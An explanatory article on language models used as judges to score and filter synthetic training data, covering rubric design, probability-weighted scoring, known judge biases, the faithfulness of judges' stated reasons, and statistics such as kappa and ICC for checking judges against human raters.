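# Language models as raters of synthetic training data: rubric scores for coherence, naturalness and empathy, and the biases of LLM judges

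## Why are language models used to rate synthetic training data?

Synthetic data is text that a language model, called the generator, writes and that developers use to train a model, called the student. Some of this text is poor training material. In a hundred thousand generated customer-service dialogues, for example, some complaints will change halfway through, and some customers will sound like an advertisement. So developers often prompt a language model, called the judge, to score or compare the texts before training the student. The judge usually works from a rubric, a set of written criteria that describes what earns each score. The generator and the judge are often the same model.

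*Identify, Classify, Act* (2026), a paper about language models that encounter instructions inside the documents they read, uses a judge to rate each synthetic sample for naturalness from 1 to 5 and discards any sample that scores below 5. The criteria include whether the user's requests sound real and whether the document looks like a natural example of its kind. A 5 means no meaningful weakness, a 3 is a borderline case, and a 1 is a clear failure.

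Naturalness is how much a text reads like something a person would write or say in the same setting. Coherence is how well the parts of a text or dialogue connect and follow from one another. Some developers also want an affect rating, a score for the emotion a text expresses or the empathy it shows. A simple program can check whether a sum is right or a file opens, but it can't check any of these qualities, because judging them requires a reader.

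### Human raters and word-overlap measures

Synthetic datasets can be too large for people to read and rate. Lambert, in the lecture *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-Training Methods* (2026), puts Stanford's 2023 Alpaca dataset at 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). OpenThoughts 3, from 2025, has 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 250 years just to read OpenThoughts 3.

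Language models are also much cheaper than human raters. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a human preference judgement costs from $1 to more than $10, while one from a strong language model costs less than a cent. At those prices, one judgement for each OpenThoughts 3 prompt would cost at least $1.2 million from people and under $12,000 from a model.

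Ratings from language models are cheaper than human ratings, but they also contain different kinds of errors. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human feedback has high noise and low bias, while AI feedback has low noise and high bias. This difference matters a lot for filtering, because one annotator's careless errors mostly cancel out over a large dataset, while a model that scores long answers too highly does so across all 1.2 million examples.

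Programs that count the words a text shares with a reference text are even cheaper, and researchers relied on them for years. BLEU (2002) measures how many of a text's short word sequences also occur in the reference, and ROUGE (2004) measures a similar overlap for summaries. Both need a reference, which a newly generated dialogue usually doesn't have.

Even with a reference, word overlap is a poor measure of quality when many different answers would be fine. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (2016) gives the example of a chat in which one friend suggests seeing a movie, and a reasonable reply can get a BLEU score of 0 because its wording differs from that of the recorded reply. In the paper's two datasets, word-overlap scores had a small positive correlation with human judgements on Twitter small talk and none on technical support chat. Overlap is more informative for summaries,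 but *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (2026) still reports a correlation of only about 0.4 there, where 1 would be a perfect match.

Word-overlap measures do sometimes agree with human graders. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, BLEU correlated at 0.70 with human grades on 45 solutions, and ROUGE at 0.68. But the human graders worked from the same reference solution as the measures, so some correlation was almost guaranteed. Word overlap seems usable when there is one reference answer to match, but people filtering synthetic conversations rarely have one.

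### The arrival of LLM judges

Language models took over the rating of synthetic data once they were good enough at it, which Lambert places at the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of language models as judges. It introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended two-turn questions, and found that GPT-4's choices between chatbot answers matched people's more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched each other. It also named three biases. Position bias is a preference for a text because of where it appears in the prompt. When the order of two similar answers was swapped, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in 65% of cases and Anthropic's Claude-v1 in 24%. Verbosity bias, or length bias, is a preference for longer texts of equal quality. When an answer's list was padded with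 a reworded copy of itself, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. Self-enhancement bias, now usually called self-preference, is a judge's tendency to favour its own text beyond what the quality warrants. GPT-4 and Claude-v1 rated their own answers more generously than people did and GPT-3.5 did not, but there were too few data to establish whether the models had this bias.

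Those models are long out of date, but *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found all three biases in newer judges that read images as well as text. Padding swayed these judges more than order did. Rubric scoring and data selection also go back to 2023, when G-Eval used GPT-4 to score texts against written criteria and AlpaGasus used a model's scores to filter the Alpaca dataset.

Zheng and colleagues described two basic ways to use a language model as a judge. In pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two texts or declares a tie. In pointwise scoring, it scores one text at a time. Comparing every pair quickly takes many calls, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of texts, and 1,000 texts make 499,500 pairs. Pairwise comparison also doesn't show whether both texts are bad. Pointwise scoring needs only one call per text, and a developer can use the scores as a filter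 by choosing a cut-off. However, it can miss small differences between texts, and the scores may drift when someone replaces the judge model, so the same cut-off may let through quite different texts.

### One pipeline from start to finish

*From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) shows how a filter works in practice. Its synthetic data consists of trajectories, which are full records of an AI agent's work on a task: the messages, the commands and the files it opened. GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, invents a task and a step-by-step plan, then carries out the task with the plan in view. The student model will not have a plan when it works, so the researchers remove the plan from the training text. An example is spoiled if the agent's own messages still mention the plan.

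A separate session of GLM-5.2 then acts as judge. It reads the task, the trajectory and the finished product, but not the plan. The rubric has no scale, only four pass-or-fail questions:

- Does the product do what the task asked, with real data in it?
- Did the agent respect the limits on protected files?
- Does the trajectory read like the work of a natural, competent agent?
- Did the agent actually run the software that the task was about?

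The judge writes a one-sentence reason for each verdict, and a trajectory has to pass on all four counts to stay.

Of 4,413 trajectories, 2,871 (65%) passed. Among the 1,542 that failed, the judge recorded 895 incorrect or incomplete products, 431 cases in which the agent had not really run the software, 385 unnatural or "meta-level" trajectories, and 129 violations of file access. These counts total more than 1,542 because one trajectory can fail in several ways. In one unnatural trajectory, the agent wrote "The task's step 7 says", which makes no sense to a reader who has never seen a step 7, though the agent's work may have been fine.

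The 385 supports only limited conclusions, because the judge's instructions are to fail any trajectory that refers to an outside plan or to step numbers. This is close to a factual check and much easier than telling lively dialogue from stilted dialogue.

To test the judge, the researchers drew 100 trajectories at random from the unfiltered set and gave them to a second judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, with the same criteria. The two models reached the same overall verdict on 91% of them, well above the 55% or so expected if each had passed 65% of trajectories at random. This is evidence that the filter would have kept much the same data with GPT-6 Sol as the judge. No human raters took part, so the test doesn't show whether people would have kept the same data.

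LLM judges can agree with each other much more than they agree with people. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three judges rated how comprehensive some legal analyses were. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the judges scored 0.41 among themselves and the three human annotators scored 0.09. Each judge's ratings correlated only weakly with the human average, at 0.16 to 0.33. Some of that gap is probably due to the human ratings, since any judge would struggle to match annotators who barely agree with one another. Human disagreement is less of a problem in *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of grammar and translation, where the human raters agreed fairly well (0.69 on the same kind of scale). Its judges still correlated at about 0.83 with each other and only about 0.65 with individual people.

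Judges can also all err in the same direction, which is worse for a filter than scattered mistakes. All four judges in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) were more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians on a sample of 50 answers. GPT-5.5 was too lenient 16 times and too strict once. A panel of such judges would accept the same bad texts.

### Four uses of a score

The simplest way to use a score is to discard texts that score low. *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* (2026) notes that most synthetic-data frameworks do nothing more with the rejected texts. For the Japanese LLM-jp-4 models, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b wrote reasoning and answers and then rated them from 1 to 5 for accuracy, fluency, detail, relevance and overall quality. Only texts that scored 5 on every criterion went into training, according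 to the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026). *Identify, Classify, Act* uses the same cut-off, which turns a five-point scale into pass or fail.

However, a perfect score doesn't guarantee that an example is well-formed. *DKL* (2026) applied a similar rule to question-and-answer pairs for a test set, dropping every pair that scored below 10 out of 10. This removed about 71% of the pairs that people had found ill-formed, but the other 29% or so had perfect scores.

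The second use is to send the text back for **revision**. *Benchmarking and Standardization of Evaluation Protocols* (Amiruddin, NeurIPS 2025) describes a gatekeeper with nine layers, each with its own rubric. One layer covers factual accuracy, and another covers whether the tone suits the audience. When a text fails a layer, the judge writes repair instructions, a model revises or regenerates the text, and the judge scores it again. Only a text that passes all nine layers is accepted. Amiruddin built the system for synthetic benchmarks, which test models instead of training them, and reports that the results agreed better with human raters than data from a single round of filtering. The same loop would work on training data, but revising a text until a judge passes it risks fitting the text to the judge's errors.

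Scores can also **label a preference pair**, which is two answers to one prompt with one marked as better. Some training methods use such pairs to make the student more likely to write the preferred answer and less likely to write the other. The LLM-jp-4 developers sampled four answers to each prompt and had gpt-oss-120b score each one, mostly for helpfulness from 1 to 10. The highest-scoring answer became the preferred one and the lowest the rejected one. For helpfulness, they kept a pair only if the top score was above 6 and the gap was at least 2. They also discarded pairs in which one answer was more than one and a half times as long as the other, to keep length bias out of the labels. This left about 154,000 pairs for the smaller of the two models.

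The same scores can be used for both filtering and preference labelling. *Modular Techniques for Synthetic Long-Context Data Generation* (Subramanian and Verma, 2025) describes a pipeline from the software company ServiceNow in which a judge that takes no part in generation rates coherence, tone and several other qualities. The pipeline uses these scores to remove bad texts and create preference data.

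Finally, scores can **describe a finished dataset** without changing it. The tool in OpenDataArena's *LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* rates every question and answer from 1 to 10 on qualities such as clarity, coherence and completeness, and adds the scores to the data file. It helps to check the prompts before using these scores, because coherence is defined differently for questions and answers. A question's coherence score measures whether it is free of internal contradictions, while an answer's also measures how well it fits the question.

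An accurate rating of the data's quality does not guarantee that the data will be useful. *Corpus Quality Improves, Retrieval Utility Does Not* (2026) compared four versions of a question-and-answer collection that its pipeline had made from recorded speech. Four judges and six human experts ranked the versions in the same order, so the improvement in quality was probably real. But a search system that used the better versions did not find the right material any more accurately.

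## How does a model turn a rubric into a score?

In pointwise scoring, the judge gets one prompt for each text. The prompt usually contains a criterion, a description of what earns each score, the text and instructions for formatting the answer. The judge replies with a number, sometimes with a few sentences of reasoning before or after it. That number depends partly on the rubric and partly on what the judge learned about good writing in training, and it isn't obvious which matters more.

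### A rubric for synthetic dialogues

*ToolWeave* (Khandelwal, Punnavajhala and colleagues, 2026) presents a pipeline that generates dialogues in which an assistant uses software tools, such as a support-ticket system. To describe the finished data, the paper uses a judge to rate 200 of its own dialogues and 200 from each of two earlier pipelines, ToolFlow and ToolDial.

With this prompt, the judge gives four scores from 1 to 5 in a single call: naturalness, coherence, helpfulness and accuracy. For naturalness, the judge should consider only the user's side of the conversation, checking whether the requests and behavior resemble those of real users, who, according to the prompt, rarely ask similar questions one after another. For coherence, the judge should check whether each request relates to the ones before it and whether events happen in a sensible order. The judge should lower the coherence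 score sharply if a tool returns a result before the assistant has called it.

The prompt contains examples of bad dialogues, with instructions to score anything like them 1 or 2 and to be strict. It doesn't describe the five levels, so the judge has no guidance on how to tell a 3 from a 4. In one example of poor coherence, the user asks for the capital of France and then for the capital of Germany, and the assistant answers both correctly. Most people would call that coherent, and a judge that followed the example closely would penalise ordinary follow-up questions.

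The judge writes each score and then a brief comment. Khandelwal and colleagues ran it once per dialogue at temperature 0, a setting at which the model always writes the most probable next token. ToolWeave averaged 4.38 for naturalness and 4.12 for coherence, ToolFlow 3.95 and 2.94, and ToolDial 3.38 and 3.42.

The prompt's wording changes what these averages mean. The paper's main text describes naturalness as the human-likeness of the conversation, but the prompt applies it only to the user, so a dialogue with a stilted assistant could still earn a 5. The main text names GPT-5-mini as the judge and the appendix names Llama-3-405B, so it is unclear which model gave the scores. GPT-5-mini also wrote the ToolFlow dialogues and one version of the ToolWeave data, so the judge may have been rating its own text.

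### From probabilities to a score

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the score is the token it outputs. If a judge assigns 55% to 4 and 45% to 3, it writes 4 at temperature 0, just as it would if it had assigned 99% to 4.

In *G-Eval* (2023), Liu, Iter and colleagues proposed using the probabilities themselves. They start with a prompt that briefly describes the task and one criterion, such as the coherence of a news summary. The model first writes a list of evaluation steps: read the article and find its main points, check whether the summary presents them in a clear order, then assign a score from 1 to 5. The researchers add these steps to the prompt, followed by the article, the summary and a form with a blank next to the word "Coherence", where the model fills in only the number.

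The final score is the average of the possible scores, each weighted by its probability:

score = p(s₁) × s₁ + p(s₂) × s₂ + … + p(sₙ) × sₙ

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores the rubric allows, and p(s₁) is the probability that the judge writes s₁. Liu and colleagues found that one score, often 3, tended to dominate, and that models wrote whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals, so many texts of different quality tied. With averaging, a summary could get a score such as 2.59.

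Research on emergent misalignment uses the same method on a scale from 0 to 100. Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model trained on one narrow kind of bad data, such as harmful medical advice, to behave badly on unrelated questions. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, uses such averages to score answers for alignment and coherence. Suppose the judge puts 60% on an alignment score of 30 and 40% on a score of 40:

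0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 40 = 18 + 16 = 34

The most likely number for the first answer is 30. For a second answer, the judge puts 60% on 30 and 40% on 20, so the most likely number is again 30, but the average is 26. Saxena counts an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, so the two answers can fall on opposite sides of the alignment cutoff if scored by the average, but not if scored by the most likely number. Averaging is also useful for filtering, where a developer has to rank thousands of texts and a five-point scale leaves most of them tied.

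An average can also hide disagreement, since a judge split evenly between 0 and 100 produces the same 50 as a judge that is certain of 50. A developer who wants to send doubtful texts to a person would need to look at the spread of scores as well.

The formula works only if the probabilities of the allowed scores add up to 1, but some probability goes to other tokens, such as the start of a sentence. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, therefore divide the weighted sum by the total probability on valid scores. If a judge puts 30% on a score of 30, 20% on a score of 40 and the remaining 50% on words, the weighted sum is 17, and dividing by 0.5 gives 34. Their judge can also signal that the model refused to answer. They leave an answer out of the main analysis if valid scores and the refusal signal together get less than 25% of the probability.

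Developers can't always see these probabilities. Some services return only the most likely tokens, and *Position* (2026), a critique of misalignment research, computes its averages from the top 20. GPT-4 returned none in 2023, so Liu and colleagues ran it 20 times at temperature 1 and used the share of runs that gave each score as its probability. *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025) does the same on a scale from 0 to 4. For the answer that averages 34, an estimate from 20 runs would typically be off by about one point. That is accurate enough for most filters, but it requires 20 runs per text.

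A single sampled score is noisy. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) drew ten scores per response from each of 12 judges at temperature 0.7, and at least one rating in five differed from the judge's most frequent score. Temperature 0 would remove most of this noise, but not every current model offers it. Nguyen and Ghose (2026), in *Towards a Reliable and Practical Eval Pipeline*, could set the temperature of Claude Sonnet 4.6 but not of Claude Opus 4.8, GPT 5.6 Sol or Grok 4.6. When the temperature can't be set, repeated runs are the practical way to get a stable score.

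### Choices in the design of the prompt

Prompts for similar qualities can look quite different. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) prints the prompt its judge uses for coherence, and *MATO* (2026), a paper on adapting models to users' preferences, prints a template for any criterion.

| Prompt | Scale | Criteria per call | What the prompt describes | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khandelwal and colleagues | 1–5 | Four | The criteria, with examples that deserve 1 or 2 | After the score |
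| Liu and colleagues | 1–5 | One | The criterion and evaluation steps | None, only the score |
| *Conditional misalignment* | 0–100 | One | The scores 0, 50 and 100 | None, only the score |
| *MATO* | 1–5 | One | Every score | Before the score |

"Coherence" means different things in different prompts. In *Conditional misalignment*, a completely wrong answer can score 100 if it is clear, and the judge should ignore whether it is logical. In *ToolWeave*, the judge should mainly consider the logical connection between turns. A coherence score of 80 out of 100 in the first is therefore not equivalent to 4 out of 5 in the second.

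A judge model can score several criteria in one call or each criterion in a separate call. A single call costs less, but the judge's assessment of one quality can affect its scores for the others. Psychologists have documented this halo effect in human raters since 1920. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a similar problem in language models, which it calls rubric interference. The judgement on one criterion changes with the other criteria in the call, even though the text is the same. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) therefore uses separate calls by default.

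People may be worse than models at keeping criteria apart. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured how strongly scores for different criteria moved together, after a statistical adjustment, when 12 LLM judges and human raters scored student essays. On one set of essays, the median for the LLM judges was 0.19, against 0.36 and 0.47 for two people. On another, it was 0.37, against 0.53 and 0.59. The absolute values depend heavily on the adjustment, so only comparisons within one analysis mean much. The *ToolWeave* scores also suggest that a judge can keep criteria apart in a single call, since ToolFlow beat ToolDial on naturalness and lost to it on coherence. Scoring each criterion in a separate call still seems worth the money when a filter has a separate cut-off for each one.

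*Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2024) tested how much a more detailed rubric brings LLM judges closer to human ratings. It used eight datasets with human ratings on 34 criteria and gave several judges three kinds of prompt. One asked only for the quality of the response, one named the criterion, and one defined the criterion and described every score. By the paper's summary, the detailed rubrics raised the correlation with human ratings by at most 4%. For GPT-4 Turbo, the correlation was 0.468 with the name alone and 0.469 with the full rubric. The correlation rose more for the small Llama 3 8B, from 0.294 to 0.352, and fell for Phi-3, from 0.367 to 0.334.

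Those models are now old, and the result isn't a good reason to drop the descriptions. If a judge scores every text one point too high, the correlation stays the same, but a filter that keeps everything above 4 lets through far too many texts. Nguyen and Ghose make this point about software tests, where the requirement is usually a fixed threshold. Descriptions can show the judge where the threshold lies, but Murugadoss and colleagues didn't measure whether this works.

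*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that Huynh and colleagues found that representative examples, added context and separate calls tended to bring judges' scores for essays and instruction following closer to people's, while more complex rubrics tended to move them further away. *Agreement Without Alignment* itself found that clarifying a rubric made judges agree more with each other but not with people.

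A scale from 0 to 100 gives more detail than one from 1 to 5 only if the judge uses the extra values. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, two of the judges gave even the rejected responses average scores between 7 and 8 out of 10, leaving much of the scale unused. Few developers could also write a distinct description for each of a hundred levels. Five described levels with probability-weighted averaging seem better, because the descriptions stay manageable and the scores can still fall between whole numbers.

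The coarsest option is a checklist of yes-or-no questions, and the score is the share answered "yes". Nguyen and Ghose tested one on news summaries with four recent models. For coherence, the checklist scores were further from human ratings than scores from an ordinary prompt. They got the smallest errors on every criterion by training a small statistical model to turn the checklist answers into a score, but this requires human ratings.

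A language model writes from left to right, so a comment that comes after the score can't have influenced it. The comments in *ToolWeave* come after the score, so they may help a developer understand it but can't improve it. Reasoning that comes before the score can improve it, but the evidence from G-Eval is modest. Removing the evaluation steps lowered GPT-4's average correlation with human ratings only from 0.514 to 0.500, and those steps were general instructions, written before the model had seen any particular text.

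Reasoning first also makes the probabilities harder to use. Once the judge has written that a dialogue is confusing, it may put nearly all the probability on low scores, and the average then reflects that one line of reasoning. Running the whole call several times avoids this because the judge generates new reasoning each time.

### Does the judge follow the rubric?

If GPT-4 Turbo does as well with only the name of a criterion as with a full rubric, it may already have learned the word's meaning. It may also be scoring the text's overall quality, regardless of the rubric.

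Murugadoss and colleagues found that perplexity matched human ratings of text quality more closely than prompted scores did. Perplexity requires no scoring prompt and is low when a model can easily predict the words in a text. For criteria of text quality, its correlation with human ratings was 0.51, compared with 0.44 for prompted scores. For fluency, the correlation was 0.430 for perplexity and 0.312 for scores prompted with the full rubric.

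For naturalness the result was reversed. Perplexity had a correlation of only 0.274 with human ratings and the full rubric 0.466, although a prompt that just asked about quality had 0.454. On the Topical-Chat dialogues, the correlation was 0.189 for perplexity and 0.426 for the full rubric. Predictable text isn't necessarily natural conversation, so a developer who filters dialogues shouldn't replace the judge with a perplexity score. Some of the study's figures also look unreliable. Perplexity had a correlation of 1.000 with human ratings of harmlessness, which suggests that a few criteria had very little data.

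The study's comparison of perplexity with human ratings shows that a judge could agree fairly well with people on fluency without using the rubric. Because the study didn't compare perplexity with the judges' own scores, it doesn't show that judges give predictable text higher scores, which is a possible explanation of self-preference discussed later.

A more direct test is to change the rubric and keep the text. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026, not the 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues) did this with 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench and responses by Gemma and LLaMA models. Another model reversed the meaning of each criterion, so a response that met the original should fail the new one. The verdict flipped in only 16.8% of the Gemma pairs and 32.2% of the LLaMA pairs.

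Most verdicts stayed the same when the rubric was reversed, which suggests that judges often don't apply the criteria as written. Part of the failure may come from the reversed rubrics, which a small model, Mistral-7B, wrote and the researchers spot-checked. A reversed medical criterion can also require something perverse, such as rewarding a response for leaving out a warning, and a judge might fail to apply it while following a sensible rubric quite well.

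The numbers assigned to a rubric's levels also affect a judge's scores. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) renumbered the levels of its rubrics but kept their descriptions, so that a high number could stand for a bad text. If a judge followed the descriptions, its scores would agree with the originals once converted back. Across 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, the conversion never improved agreement beyond that of a simple repeat run, and the researchers conclude that the numbering influences scores independently of the descriptions. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) found that paraphrasing a rubric tends to shift scores more under methods that use it in its raw form than under a method that first converts it into a fixed scoring specification.

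A developer can run a small version of these tests before filtering any data. If coherence scores stay the same when the dialogue turns are shuffled, or if naturalness scores hardly change when the rubric is changed to reward stiff, unnatural speech, the judge is probably scoring something other than the quality named in the rubric.

### Do the judge's reasons explain its score?

Many prompts ask for a reason along with the score, and reading these reasons may make a developer feel well informed about what the filter is doing. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested whether such reasons reflect what influenced the verdict. It used five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, to compare pairs of summaries.

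In most of the experiments, the same language model had paraphrased both summaries, so they were similar in quality. The researchers then changed only the labels. A judge might see no labels, correct labels naming the kind of system that wrote each summary, swapped labels, or an impressive but meaningless badge. Since the texts stayed the same, any systematic change in the verdict or the explanation had to come from the label. This design supports causal claims, unlike a study that only reads the judge's explanations.

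In one experiment, the judges gave verdicts on summaries with swapped labels and then saw the correct labels. When the prompt asked directly for a verdict and a short explanation, the judges changed between 76% and 85% of their verdicts, although the summaries stayed the same. The swapped labels alone hardly moved the direct verdicts towards the summary that the label favoured.

The explanations changed with the labels even when the verdict stayed the same. Tapwal and colleagues measured the distance between explanations given with and without labels, on a scale from 0 (identical meaning) to 1 (opposite meaning), and report values of 0.75 to 0.81. These values are hard to take literally, because two explanations of the same verdict on the same texts should never be close to opposites. The wording of the explanations is clearer evidence. With misleading or meaningless labels, Mistral-7B's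 explanations leaned towards the label in about 43% of the cases where its verdict had stayed the same, while those of Gemma, Qwen and Zephyr did so in at most 10%.

The researchers also rewrote one summary in a more confident tone without changing its facts. The share of direct verdicts favouring the confident version rose by 4 to 11 percentage points, and 48% to 67% of the explanations matched the new tone, for instance by praising the summary's precision. A reader of those explanations would conclude that the judge had rewarded precision.

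Asking the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency made this worse, increasing the shift to between 8 and 14 points. In the printed version of that prompt, the verdict still comes before the explanation, so the judge could pick a winner first and then assess the criteria to match. A stricter procedure worked much better. The judge first wrote notes on each criterion, with quotations from the texts and no verdict. It then scored the summaries from those notes alone, without adding to or editing them, and the scores determined the winner. The shift caused by the confident tone fell to at most 2 points, and only 5% to 22% of verdicts changed when the correct labels appeared.

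Some of that improvement comes from ties, which can't favour a label. The strict procedure produced a tie for 82% to 94% of equivalent pairs, while the direct prompt almost never did. A tie is the right answer for near-identical summaries, but the experiments provide less evidence about texts that differ in quality. The study also reports no confidence intervals, and its judges are far smaller than the models that usually filter synthetic data. A current frontier model might well ignore the labels, but treating its explanations as a record of how it reached the score would still be unwise without running the same kind of test.

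Nguyen and Ghose use a small statistical model to combine the judge's yes-or-no checklist answers, so they can calculate exactly how much each answer raised or lowered the final score without asking for explanations. A developer might see, for example, that a summary lost most of its points on a question about the order of its sentences. The calculation can't show why the judge answered "no", but a person can check a single answer against the text in a few seconds.

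## How are a model's ratings checked against human raters?

A validation study compares a judge's scores for a sample of texts with human ratings of the same texts. A developer needs one to find out whether a dialogue that gets a 4 from the judge would also get a 4 from people, because shuffling a dialogue's turns or reversing a rubric shows only whether the judge responds to the quality it should be scoring.

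### A validation study, step by step

The developer first chooses the texts. A random sample may contain few bad ones, so researchers often draw from the low, middle and high parts of the judge's range. Contreras (2026) did this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, a study of how language models behave. Each of the 25 models answered 20 everyday prompts five times. From these 2,500 answers, Contreras picked 300 that covered every model, every prompt and all three thirds of the judges' scores.

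Several people then rate the texts with the same rubric as the judge. They shouldn't see the judge's scores or know which model wrote a text, since either could sway them. The three raters in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) were shown neither. Contreras's 151 online raters started with two practice items. To check their attention, each session included an item whose answer was treated as known because the LLM judges agreed on it. Contreras sensibly kept raters who missed these items, since excluding them could have left mainly raters who agreed with the judges.

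To measure how well people agree, at least two of them must rate some of the same texts. *iRULER* (2026) reduced the work by having two English tutors rate the same 24 essays and split another 72 between them, so its estimate of human agreement rests on only 24 essays.

Agreement also depends on who the human raters are. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), two LLM judges reached a weighted kappa (explained below) of at least 0.80 on one criterion and 0.68 on another against the researchers' own scores. Against two outside raters, who hadn't helped to build the rubric, the figures were 0.72 and 0.59. Outside raters seem the better test if the rubric is meant to describe what ordinary readers would notice.

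A small validation study is affordable. For *Eye of Judgement*, Martynov, Mordasheva and colleagues (2025) paid experts $262,316 for 467,751 scores of Russian texts, at about 3.1 minutes a score. At the same pace and hourly wage, three people could each rate 200 texts on three criteria in a total of 93 hours, for about $1,000. A much smaller study is risky because with 100 texts, a measured agreement of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way.

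After collecting the ratings, the developer measures how well the human raters agree with each other and then how well the judge agrees with them. The measured agreement depends a lot on the statistic used.

### What the statistics measure

**Raw agreement** is the share of texts to which two raters give the same score. It doesn't correct for agreement by chance. Suppose two raters each give a 5 to 90% of texts and a 4 to the rest, without reading any of them. Both give a 5 to 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of texts and a 4 to 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they agree on 82% of texts.

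Kappa corrects for this. *AdversaBench* (2026) gives the usual formula:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the raters would agree if each kept to their own mix of scores but ignored the texts. Here it is 82%, so kappa is (0.82 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0. Kappa can also be much lower than raw agreement in real ratings. Two people who graded GPT-5's open-ended maths answers for *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (2026) agreed on 70% of them, with a kappa of 0.00. The judge in *LexRubric* (2026) agreed with legal experts on 79% of rubric items, with a kappa of 0.59.

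When one score dominates, chance agreement is so high that a few disagreements lower kappa sharply. If the two raters above agreed on 91% of texts, kappa would still be only 0.5. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and *High Agreement and High Prevalence* recommends a different statistic once one outcome makes up more than 60% of cases. The low value is still informative for a filter, because when nearly every text gets a 5, the few that don't are the ones that matter, and kappa depends heavily on them.

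Plain kappa also treats a 4 against a 5 as just as bad as a 1 against a 5. **Weighted kappa** counts large disagreements more heavily, usually by squaring the gap:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared gap / average squared gap expected by chance)

Quadratically weighted kappa counts a four-point gap between two ratings 16 times as much as a one-point gap. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) used a judge whose five-level scores matched the human label exactly in 66.7% of cases and came within one level in 98.5%, with a weighted kappa of 0.84. That kappa is a fair summary if small misses are harmless, but if texts are filtered by a cut-off between two levels, a one-level miss can decide whether a text stays in the dataset.

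**Rank correlation** measures how closely two raters agree on the order of the texts, regardless of how high their scores are. It runs from −1 (opposite order) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (same order). Suppose people give 400 texts scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, a hundred of each, and a judge scores every text exactly one point higher. The correlation is 1, even though the judge never gives the same score as the people. A developer who keeps every text the judge scores 4 or above would keep 200 texts, including 100 that people scored only 3.

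**Intraclass correlation** (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the texts. As *Robust Permutation Test of Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Assessing Agreement* explains, the rest comes from some raters being stricter or more lenient overall, or is unexplained. The "absolute agreement" version of ICC counts differences in strictness as error, and the "consistency" version leaves them out, so the judge that scores one point too high gets about 0.71 for absolute agreement and 1 for consistency.

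An ICC can describe the reliability of a single rater or of the average of several. If single raters have an ICC of 0.20, the average of ten such raters has an ICC of about 0.71, even though the individual raters are no more reliable. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, warn that an ICC is impossible to interpret unless researchers report which version they used.

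The two invented cases give very different results:

| Statistic | Two raters at random, 90% fives | Judge always one point too high |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 82% | 0% |
| Agreement within one point | 100% | 100% |
| Kappa | 0 | −0.23 |
| Weighted kappa | 0 | 0.71 |
| Rank correlation | 0 | 1 |
| ICC, consistency | 0 | 1 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | 0 | 0.71 |
| Difference between average scores | 0 | 1 |

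Agreement within one point is perfect in both cases, so this measure is nearly useless when scores are close together. Weighted kappa can be fairly high even for a judge that never gives the right score.

Which statistic to use depends on what the scores are for. Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie (2018), in *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, point out that consistent order is enough for picking the highest- and lowest-rated items, while selecting items above a fixed score requires absolute agreement. A developer who keeps the top 20% of texts can therefore ignore a constant offset between the judge's scores and the human scores. If the developer instead keeps every text scored above 4, the offset changes which texts are kept, so the developer should at least compare the judge's average score with the human average.

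A judge's offset from human scores varies with what it is rating, so moving the cut-off by a fixed amount can't fully correct it. The judge in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* scored work produced with GPT models 0.33 points above the human average and work produced with Claude models 0.16 above it. In *M-GATE*, the judges scored 0.29 points below people for widely used languages and level with them for languages with little training data. According to the paper, this doesn't affect the ranking of models, since the same judges score all of them. But a filter with one cut-off for every language would be stricter on the widely used ones.

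### How much agreement is enough?

Researchers often label kappa values, but the labels aren't standard. *AdversaBench* calls 0.6 to 0.8 "moderate", while *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) calls its judge's 0.71 "substantial". Kappa also depends on how the scores are distributed, so Geijer and colleagues advise against comparing it between studies except in broad terms.

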